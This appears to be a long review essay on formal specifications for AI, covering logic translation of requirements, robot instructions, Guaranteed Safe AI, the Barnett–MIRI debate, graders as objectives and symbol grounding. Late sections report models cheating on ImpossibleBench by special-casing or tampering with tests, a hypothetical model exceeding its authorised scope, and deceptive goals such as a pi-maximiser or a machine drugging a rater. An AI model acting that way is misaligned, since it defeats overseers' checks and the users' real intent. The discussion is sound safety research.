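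The two languages must differ in structure as well as vocabulary. For example, one language might build the statement "if p, then q" from two parts, the ready-made phrase "if p, then …" and "q", while the other might build it from three, "if …, then …", "p" and "q". The model therefore cannot translate a formula between them by replacing words one at a time, and has to work out the structure again.

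The method outperformed the strongest alternative in five of six comparisons. The alternatives were plain generation, voting, and translating a specification into English and back into logic. The table gives the percentage of accepted specifications that passed every test of correct behaviour and rejected every faulty variant. HumanEval+ extends HumanEval, and LiveCodeBench contains harder problems from programming competitions.

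| Benchmark | Model | Strongest rival | Two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | GPT-5.4 mini | 35.6 | 43.5 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen3.6-Flash, without reasoning | 58.8 | 68.5 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen3.6-Flash, with reasoning | 70.6 | 68.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5.4 mini | 26.4 | 50.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3.6-Flash, without reasoning | 43.7 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3.6-Flash, with reasoning | 57.9 | 63.9 |

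Dai and colleagues summarise these results as gains of 12.0 per cent on HumanEval+ and 42.9 per cent on LiveCodeBench, which are averages of relative gains. For example, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 26.4 to 50.4 on LiveCodeBench, which is 24 percentage points but a relative gain of 91 per cent.

The drawback of this method is that it usually accepts no specification. It accepted one for only 29.8 per cent of HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8 per cent of LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73.3 and 48.8 per cent for voting. However, the model's initial attempts included a correct specification for only 39.2 and 13.0 per cent of the tasks, so many of the specifications accepted by voting must have been wrong. For verification, leaving a task unresolved is probably better than approving a specification that faulty programs can satisfy.

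Using two languages also didn't make the model's errors independent. On HumanEval+, when two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2 per cent of the time if both were in ordinary logical notation, and 21.9 per cent if they were in different languages. On LiveCodeBench, the corresponding rates were 10.1 and 5.7 per cent. Both models are small or built for speed, so the strongest current models might well do better. But even in the best of these results, about three in ten accepted specifications were wrong, on short tasks whose inputs and outputs are numbers, text and lists.

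### Why the user remains the judge

The same experiments included an ambiguity that agreement among specifications could not resolve. A HumanEval task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it (such as "bca" for "abc"), occurs inside another word. The description doesn't specify what to do if one of the words is empty. In one of the two languages, eight of ten specifications required the answer "false" when the word to look for was empty, and in the other all ten required "true". The benchmark's official answer is "true", but a user could reasonably want either. Dai and colleagues say that the user or whoever wrote the requirement must confirm how to resolve such an ambiguity.

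Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, represent a user's intent as the set U of all programs she would accept. A formal specification s also defines a set, the programs that satisfy it, and a computer can check whether a program belongs to that set. But nobody can write a test for membership in U, because only the user knows what is in it, and she may not be able to read programs. An experimenter can therefore only compare s with a stand-in for U chosen by someone other than the user, such as a reference program, a set of tests or another specification. Lahiri likewise concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

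The Astrogator system lets the user inspect a formal query written in a language that resembles English. It works with Ansible, a language for setting up and managing remote computers. Once the user confirms the query, a verifier checks the model's code against it. On 21 tasks, the verifier proved code correct in 83 per cent of cases where it was correct, and identified incorrect code in 92 per cent. These figures measure how well the code's behaviour can be checked against a query, not whether users notice when the query omits something they want. For example, a user who asks for a file at a certain location may have unstated wishes about its contents and owner, but a query that mentions only the location allows any contents.

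Astrogator's terms refer to files, packages and user accounts, which a computer can identify exactly, but its checks also depend on facts about the environment. The mathematical package NumPy has a different name on some versions of Linux, and a tool that installs it on one system fails on another. Model-written code often got such details wrong. The verifier can catch these errors only if somebody has described each operating system correctly.

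In some cases, a published standard can stand in for a user's private intent. Lahiri cites 3DGen, which has translated the English documents defining 20 standard network formats into a formal language and generated parsers that provably follow the resulting specifications. The guarantee covers only the step from specification to parser, so somebody still has to judge whether the specification matches the English. A written standard also doesn't always secure agreement, as the attempt to specify PDF showed.

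### Instructions to robots

A robot's instructions are about cups, rooms and people. Researchers often translate them into temporal logic. Take the instruction "Fetch my coffee from the kitchen and bring it to my desk, but stay out of the nursery." A translator might produce

$$\mathsf{F}(\textit{kitchen} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\textit{desk}) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{nursery},$$

which requires the robot to reach the kitchen, later reach the desk, and never enter the nursery. The formula captures the order of the visits, but an empty-handed robot can satisfy it. A better translation would add the proposition *holding-coffee* at the desk.

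The propositions *kitchen* and *nursery* can get their meaning from a map on which someone has marked the rooms, since the robot can compare its estimated position with their boundaries. *Holding-coffee* needs a detector, which the translator doesn't supply. Some translators, such as nl2spec and SynthTL, show the user which part of the sentence produced each part of the formula, so that she can correct each part separately. This helps her fix mistakes about the order of the visits and about ambiguous words, but it can't fix a coffee detector that also responds to cola.

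In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025) compared three ways of telling a machine how to arrange objects. They showed 35 people eight pictures of coloured rectangles in and around a box. All eight followed the same 12 rules, which the participants were not told. Each participant then made eight arrangements that followed the patterns they had noticed, described these patterns in English, and finally wrote them in a formal language they had just learned.

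The language, called PARCC, has very few basic terms. Objects are rectangles on a flat surface, each with a class label such as "red". Two relations describe objects as separate or touching, and each includes a compass direction. A rule might require every red object to lie north of every green one. The experiment's software supplies the sizes, positions and classes, so all the ground terms have exact meanings from the start. In a warehouse, a vision system would have to draw the rectangles and decide which ones represent oranges.

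An algorithm inferred rules from each participant's arrangements by finding those that all eight arrangements satisfied and discarding any that could easily have held by chance. Suppose each arrangement contains three red objects, 24 in total. If a randomly placed red object satisfies a rule half the time, all 24 would do so with a probability of 0.5²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million, so the algorithm keeps the rule. If a random object satisfies it 95 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.95²⁴, or 29 per cent. This is above the algorithm's limit of 5 per cent, so it discards the rule.

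On average, the rules inferred from a participant's arrangements included 92 per cent of the 12 original rules, compared with 61 per cent for the English descriptions and 28 per cent for the participants' own formal specifications. Some participants who wrote that objects should "cluster" around a corner always placed them against the walls, while others only placed them nearby. Participants mostly agreed that new arrangements generated from the inferred rules matched their own, and disagreed that arrangements generated from their formal specifications did.

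This is good evidence that people's descriptions leave out much of what they can show, and that asking them to write the formula themselves is a poor remedy. The evidence that the algorithm recovered their intent is weaker. Three of the rules appeared in only 3 per cent of the English descriptions but in 74 to 88 per cent of the inferred specifications. Participants may have followed these rules without putting them into words, or they may have copied a pattern they didn't care about. The algorithm also had the advantage of searching for rules in the same language the experimenters had used to write the originals.

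Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, measured what people leave implicit when they ask someone to do a task. Fifty people watched videos of 15 tasks and wrote the instruction they would give another person for each one, for a total of 750 instructions. Xu and Wu split each task into events, such as putting a banana in a bowl, each with an action, an object and a destination. They then checked which of these components each instruction mentioned.

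| Measure | Tasks with one event | Tasks with three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the instruction in words | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Share of components mentioned in some way | 95% | 74% |
| Share of components named directly | 89% | 27% |
| Separately described steps per event | 1.00 | 0.21 |

People wrote longer instructions for longer tasks, but not in proportion. For a task with many objects, they tended to write something like "put all the yellow objects in the left bin" and leave the reader to work out which objects were yellow and what order to move them in.

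Xu and Wu tested robot control models on 120 simulated tasks, varying how explicit the instructions were. These models turn camera images and text directly into movements, without a formal specification. The strongest model, π0.5, succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts when the instruction named every action, object and destination. The success rate fell by only 2.8 percentage points when the model had to identify objects from a description such as "the bin on the left". It fell by 11.1 points when the instruction omitted those references, and by 15.2 points when the instruction stated only a purpose, such as wanting the table cleared.

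A translator that produced a formal list of events would have to fill the same gaps. A camera can help it find the bin on the left, but nothing in the image determines whether "clear the table" means putting the cups in the sink or in the bin. Most attempts failed even with complete instructions, so a large part of the difficulty here is in carrying out the task rather than specifying it. Giving the model π0-FAST the same fully specified steps one at a time instead of all at once raised its success rate from 8.2 to 19.5 per cent.

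The ground terms in this study come from the videos. Software tracked the objects and recorded lasting changes in their positions, and a model described each change. The experimenters know what each instruction was meant to achieve because they showed the participant the result beforehand. The owner of a coffee robot has no such video of what she wants, and the robot would have to choose among outcomes that she hasn't seen.

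Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, add that an instruction can leave open which evidence the machine may rely on, which methods it may use and whose permission it needs. If an employee asks an AI agent to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved, the agent may find a suitable flight but lack the authority to pay for it. They propose writing such conditions down separately, so that somebody can inspect the gaps before the agent acts. Their scheme is conceptual, and they have not yet tested it. Some of its conditions, such as a 200-dollar limit on the extra fare, are easy to formalise because they refer to entries in a booking system.

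### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for using formal specifications in the physical world is the research programme that David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It combines a world model, a safety specification that states which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system satisfies the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a probability. For an act a, a set of world models and a specification φ, it might take the form

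$$P_W(\varphi \text{ is violated} \mid a) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every world model } W \text{ in the set}.$$

In Jackson's scheme, the world model plays the part of the environment assumptions E, and the specification plays the part of the requirement R.

For example, suppose the coffee robot drives at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then slows down by 0.5 metres per second every second. The specification is that it must never hit a person while moving. It travels 0.1 metres before braking and 1² / (2 × 0.5) = 1 metre while braking, so a verifier can prove that the robot is safe if it starts to react whenever somebody is within 1.1 metres. Engineers have done much more sophisticated proofs of this kind for aircraft collision avoidance, where the world model consists of equations of motion and the specification is a minimum distance between aircraft. In such domains,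 the physics is well understood and instruments can measure the ground terms.

The proof about the robot assumes that people stand still. If they can walk towards it at 1.5 metres per second, they cover 3.15 metres in the 2.1 seconds it needs to stop, so it must react when they are 4.25 metres away. If spilled coffee halves its braking, even that distance is too short. Critics of the programme can say that models outside well-understood domains are full of such omissions, and that nobody has a model of a household, let alone a society, that would support a useful proof. This is Smith's old objection to program verification, applied to much larger models.

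Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, for instance by allowing any walking speed up to some limit, so that the guarantee holds for every possibility the model covers. The system can also compare the model's predictions with what it observes and switch to a safe fallback when they diverge. These replies seem right for a machine that can stop safely at any moment. But allowing for more possibilities makes the machine less useful. A robot that must stop whenever anyone comes within 4.25 metres can hardly work in a kitchen, and a fallback comes too late if the first sign of an error is the harm itself.

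The British research agency ARIA set out to develop the approach in its Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple with a budget of 59 million pounds. It planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to check actions proposed by other AI systems, and to try it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Energy networks are a promising choice because their operators already describe them with equations, and engineers know how to measure the voltages and loads that a specification would refer to, for example one that keeps every line below its maximum load.

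Specifications are harder to obtain in areas where the harm has no such measure. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a specification that rules out only certain kinds of harm, and AI systems can help write it as long as people review the result. But AI translation introduces the same kinds of errors that researchers have measured in software. It is easier to prove that a system meets a specification that is too loose, so human reviewers have to notice what is missing. The experts who approved the specification for common elements did not notice that it accepted an empty list, even though it was only two lines long.

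## Does an AI that understands language still need a formal definition?

Translating English into logic produces a formula that somebody has to check. The owner of a coffee robot could instead rely on a language model, since current models apply the word "coffee" much as people do. If she describes hot water with brown dye and a caffeine tablet, the model will normally answer that someone who asked for coffee wouldn't want this. In 2018, mlogan dismissed this approach as circular. People have since built machines that usually do what they are asked, without writing out a formal objective of following instructions.

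### The case for using words

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, took GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as evidence that specifying what people value is easier than Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had claimed. They had often illustrated the danger of AI with wishes that go wrong. In a story by Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the wish comes true when she is thrown out. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the broom from the film *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron.

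Barnett's argument concerns what MIRI called value identification, which he describes as having a function that anyone can query about an outcome and that returns roughly the judgment an ordinary person would give. He does not claim that these researchers expected AI to misunderstand people. A machine that understands people perfectly but lies or stays silent does not provide such a function. GPT-4 comes close, in his view, because it answers openly and generally does what its users mean, even when they literally say something else. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a model that also accepts images whether an outcome was good or bad, and use the answers as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as human judgment. He considers a higher standard unreasonable, and points out that Yudkowsky's story doesn't require one, since the wish leaves out only judgments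 that the wisher would have made herself.

For the coffee robot, this suggests a very short objective. Let M be a fixed language model, and define

$$U(o) = P_M(\text{yes} \mid \text{description of } o,\ \text{"Does the owner have coffee?"}),$$

the probability that M answers "yes" when it reads a description of outcome o. This is an indirect definition, like Christiano's, but it consults a program that already exists instead of a hypothetical person.

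In the discussion under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, one critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others answered that a person on the phone would lack context and be too slow to consult about every decision, whereas a language model can be part of the machine that decides. The model is far more practical, but the critic's comparison shows that a definition has to be more than short. It also has to give good answers about the outcomes a machine finds when it searches for ones that get a "yes".

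### What the replies dispute

Yudkowsky answered that at no time since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people will approve of. He thinks the hard part is giving a machine a particular preference, and that better predictions help with this only as much as better ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because it means more has to get into the machine's preferences, which gives developers more ways to get it wrong. Barnett replied that he had never claimed otherwise about prediction, and that a function people can query would make the target simple again, because the machine would only have to care about that function.

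Bensinger argued that learning facts should be easier for an AI than acquiring the right goals. Reality "bites back" against false beliefs, since a machine that reasons badly about chemistry will probably make mistakes in biology and economics too. But a machine that cares nothing about human welfare can still be excellent at astrophysics. The user 1a3orn objected that training can penalize bad conduct just as strongly as false beliefs. For example, half of the training examples might reward a model for treating people well.

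The reply to 1a3orn described a machine that its developers train to make diamonds, but that really wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that making diamonds for now is the best way to do so. It makes as many diamonds as a machine that wants diamonds, so the rewards cannot favour one over the other. 1a3orn was not convinced, because developers control all the feedback and can make it more detailed as the model improves. For example, a model that has learned never to lie can then learn the exceptions. The pi example proves that rewards alone don't determine a goal, much as labelled scenes did not determine which reporter the diamond vault would get, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce a machine that wants digits of pi.

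Another comment suggests what would make such a result likely. A model that represents the world well can represent almost any goal briefly, including the wrong ones. Suppose the model needs 40 bits to pick out "what the owner means" and 35 for "what the owner will approve of". If training favours simple goals as AIXI favours short programs, it favours the second goal, which is the wrong one, by a factor of 2⁵ = 32. A better model might need only 20 and 15 bits, but the factor would still be 32. On this view, Barnett is right that understanding makes human values easier to point to, but training is no more likely to find them unless they also become easier to point to relative to rival goals. Nobody in the discussion had measured how many bits these goals take.

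Soares objected to the function itself. GPT-4 could say what to do if a friend is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but according to Soares, the hard part is to identify concepts that remain good when a powerful machine optimises for them, and good answers to such dilemmas don't reveal these. He doesn't think ordinary people can name such concepts directly either, though he believes sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, for example through extrapolated volition. If a machine consulted a model's picture of a person instead of the person, small flaws in that picture might lead to large differences in the result.

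Barnett asked Soares to name something of this kind that people can do but models would not be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares predicted that the next generation of models would not come up with proposals like extrapolated volition if trained only on text from before 1991. He added that this was only loosely related to the ability in question, and it seems to test originality more than judgment.

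The two sides therefore agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests:

| Claim | Barnett | Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger |
|---|---|---|
| An AI can tell what people mean and want. | GPT-4 nearly matched an average person. | A superintelligence certainly could. |
| A model's verdicts can serve as the function that a powerful machine maximises. | Yes, or nearly | No |
| Getting a machine to pursue a chosen function is a further, unsolved problem. | Yes | Yes, and it is most of the problem |

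Only the middle row bears directly on formal specification, and the disagreement there is partly about what the machine will do with the function. Barnett expects that evaluating a plan will usually be easier than producing it and that people can use other software to help, so the function will be able to evaluate most of the plans it receives. Yudkowsky points out that a function has to run on something physical. If the function is a person pressing a button, a capable machine may get the button pressed by drugging the person, which is a version of the delusion box. If the function is a language model, a clever description of the outcome could have the same effect.

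A year later, Barnett had not changed his mind, but he regretted his careless wording. He restated his main point as an observation about behaviour: language models rarely take instructions so literally that they produce extreme results. The dispute has continued. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, complains that the AI safety community has no standard argument for its critics to answer.

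### How a written objective becomes a score

Developers now give their models objectives in words. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 mostly explains the reasons for the conduct it describes and leaves a lot to judgment, but it also contains a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by origin, with the company's own rules first, then those of businesses that build products on its models, then users' requests. Both documents are in ordinary English, and readers can find passages they disagree with.

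A model does not acquire an objective merely because somebody gives it such a document to read, any more than a person adopts a new purpose in life on hearing "your goal is now x". The text has to affect the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. One common way is to use a second model as a grader:

1. The model in training writes several answers to a request.
2. The grader receives the request, an answer and the relevant part of the document, and returns a score for how well the answer complies.
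3. A training algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with high scores become more likely.

Anthropic described an early form of this, called Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model read a principle and used it to choose the better of two answers. Its choices became the training data for a preference model, whose scores served as rewards. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in 2024, the grader receives the text of the rules, while the model in training has to recall them.

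People can also supply the judgments themselves, in which case developers typically build the grader from a language model. As a commenter on Barnett's post noted, such a grader should start with all of the language model's knowledge. This is why a written rule can work without defining "harm" or "consent", words that appear in millions of contexts in the model's training data.

### The grader is a formal object

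A grader with fixed weights w is a mathematical function. It turns a rule s, a request x and an answer y into a score $g_w(s,x,y)$ by multiplying and adding numbers. Suppose an answer passes if its score is at least 0.5. Exact rules then settle whether any given answer passes, so the grader, together with the text it reads, meets the definition of a formal specification. (Rounding can make the same weights give slightly different scores on different hardware, so the exact definition has to include the arithmetic as well.)

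The developers have therefore still given the machine a formal objective, but it came from training instead of being written by a person. mlogan anticipated part of this in a reply under *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* He said that anyone who just wants to build an AI will obviously tell it to maximise the trainer's approval or its agreement with the training data, and asked how anybody could get from there to a proof about coffee.

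As a formal specification, the grader is excellent for testing a single answer, since it returns a score within seconds, and it can handle requests that no logical formula has ever covered. It is much worse for finding mistakes before they happen, because nobody can read a large grader's weights and list the bad answers it will accept.

Developers have to look for the grader's mistakes by sampling. Suppose they check 3,000 random answers by hand and find that the grader judged all of them correctly. If its error rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of finding no mistakes would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so they can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But this holds only for answers like the ones they sampled, and training changes which answers the model gives.

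The size of that change can be calculated in a simple case. Many training methods reward high scores but penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If training succeeds completely, the new probability of an answer is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\,g(y)/\beta},$$

where β measures how strong the penalty is. Suppose the original model gives a certain bad answer once in 1,000 times, and that the grader mistakenly scores this answer 1 and every other answer 0.5. With a strong penalty of β = 1, the bad answer remains rare, at about 0.2 per cent. With β = 0.1 its share rises to 13 per cent, and with β = 0.05 to 96 per cent. The grader is the same in all three cases and is wrong about only one answer in a thousand from the original model.

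This calculation helps explain how both sides can appeal to experience. People who ask a model for its opinion on outcomes they thought of themselves see its best performance. Yudkowsky and Soares are describing a machine that selects outcomes by the model's opinion, which is closer to the β = 0.05 case. The figures only illustrate the mechanism, because real developers stop well short of complete success and replace graders when they find a fault.

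A grader also scores a record of what happened, such as a transcript or a video, not the event itself. If the coffee robot writes "I have put a fresh cup on your desk", a grader that reads only the text cannot determine whether the report is true.

### Do the model's words refer to anything?

The argument so far has assumed that when a grader processes the word "coffee", the word is connected to actual coffee. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and training on text adjusts these vectors to predict which words come next. Harnad's question about symbols therefore also applies to vectors. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière named this version in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023).

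The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and eventually impersonates one of them. It does well in small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it has nothing useful to say, because it has never connected the words with sticks or bears. Their prediction about what text can teach has held up poorly, since present models give sensible advice about many objects they have never encountered. Bender and Koller could still say that the advice has meaning only for the person who reads it.

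By contrast, Mollo and Millière argue that some models can refer to things in the world even though they have learned only from language, according to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023). They distinguish five ways in which internal representations could be grounded and consider this kind of reference the most important. They think models achieve it through the right causal and historical relations. For example, people wrote about coffee because they drank and sold it, and those texts shaped the model. They also think that training on human feedback strengthens the connection, although some models can refer in limited domains without it. Feedback plausibly helps because people reward an answer partly for being true, so facts about coffee affect the weights a second time. Mollo and Millière leave open whether such models understand anything.

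Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by comparing models with human speakers. Someone who has only heard the name "Peano" in a conversation can use it to refer to the mathematician, because she belongs to a community where the name has a history. If that is enough for her, it may be enough for a model. Harnad disagrees. In *Language Writ Large* (2025), he argues that ChatGPT lacks direct sensory grounding and looks for features of language that could explain why it still performs so well.

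Much depends on how strict a notion of reference one adopts, but the writer of a specification may not need to choose. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms. His community's usage made it wrong for him to call a beech an elm, but didn't prevent him from doing so. Similarly, if a model's word "coffee" refers to coffee, a robot that applies the word to cola has made a mistake. If the word refers to whatever the robot's detector responds to, the robot has used it correctly. In either case, an owner who asked for coffee gets cola. Reference determines what counts as an error, but how often the robot makes one depends on how well it recognises coffee.

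### Misunderstanding, motivation and faults in the text

A machine with a written objective can fail for different reasons. A robot told to bring coffee may misunderstand the words and take any dark drink for coffee. It may also correctly say that a cup contains cola when asked, but bring it anyway because cola earns the same score. Or the text may be flawed, for instance if it asks for hot coffee at nine but forbids boiling water before ten. Barnett's evidence mostly concerns misunderstanding, while Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger worry mostly about motivation. To tell these two problems apart, an experimenter needs tasks in which understanding the text and earning the reward lead to different actions.

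*ImpossibleBench* (2025) provides such tasks for programming. Its tests contradict the written description, so a program can pass only by violating it. Suppose the text asks for a function that counts the vowels in a word, and a test expects the answer 5 for "coffee". A program that follows the text returns 3 and fails. To pass, a model can write a program that treats "coffee" as a special case, or it can tamper with the test. A model that always follows the text would never succeed, so the success rate measures how often models cheat. *ImpossibleBench* reports that frontier models cheat frequently, and that stronger models generally do so more often.

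Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain this pattern, because stronger models should be better at reading a simple description. Incomplete instructions are not a good explanation either. The instructions are incomplete if they don't say whether to follow the description or the test when the two disagree, and a programmer may reasonably wonder which one her client meant. But in neither case would the client want a function that counts vowels correctly for every word except "coffee", and a programmer who was unsure would ask.

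The remaining explanation is motivation, at least in the sense that passing the tests influences the model's behavior more than the description does. Developers commonly train programming models by rewarding them for passing tests, which would explain this influence, although the benchmark doesn't establish the cause. In these tasks, the description states the intent and the tests are the formal specification. When the two conflict, models that can read both often satisfy the tests. The tasks are artificial, though, and in ordinary work the tests and the description mostly agree, so the rate of cheating on the benchmark doesn't show how often models cheat elsewhere.

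Vojta Kovařík, another participant in the 2023 discussion, had proposed a middle position that fits these results. He thought that current language models do care about people's preferences, and that the open question is whether more powerful ones will do so *robustly*. By this he meant that they have no additional goals, generalise correctly instead of, say, maximising approval, and don't break down under much stronger optimisation. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could build a model that users can't trick into breaking its rules, even without input or output filters.

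Finding faults in the text requires a different kind of test. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated requests that force a model to choose between two legitimate values, such as being fair and helping a business make money. They gave these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the models' answers diverged strongly on more than 70,000 of them. Such divergence often pointed to a passage in the published rules that was ambiguous or conflicted with another.

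Models from different companies follow different documents, so some disagreement between them is expected and doesn't indicate a fault. In the study's other comparison, the researchers had several models judge whether an answer complied with the same document, OpenAI's Model Spec, and the judges agreed only moderately. Each judge could serve as a grader, and each would then define a different formal objective from the same words. Some of the differences probably come from errors by the judges. Others may come from the open texture of the rules, in which case there is no correct verdict for a better grader to find.

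Outside such experiments, it can be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. For example, a developer might give a model a written statement of which systems it may use and for what purpose (its authorised scope), then find in internal tests that the model sometimes exceeds it. The model may have misread the limits, recognised them but exceeded them to complete its task, or met a case they did not clearly cover.

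Testers could ask the model, separately from the task, whether the action was within its scope, and ask several people the same question. If everybody including the model says no, the failure probably came from the model's motivation. If people disagree with one another, it probably came from the text. The model's answer is weaker evidence than theirs, because training also rewards it for saying what graders like to read. Operators can also enforce part of the scope without relying on the model's interpretation, for instance by withholding the passwords to every system that is off limits.
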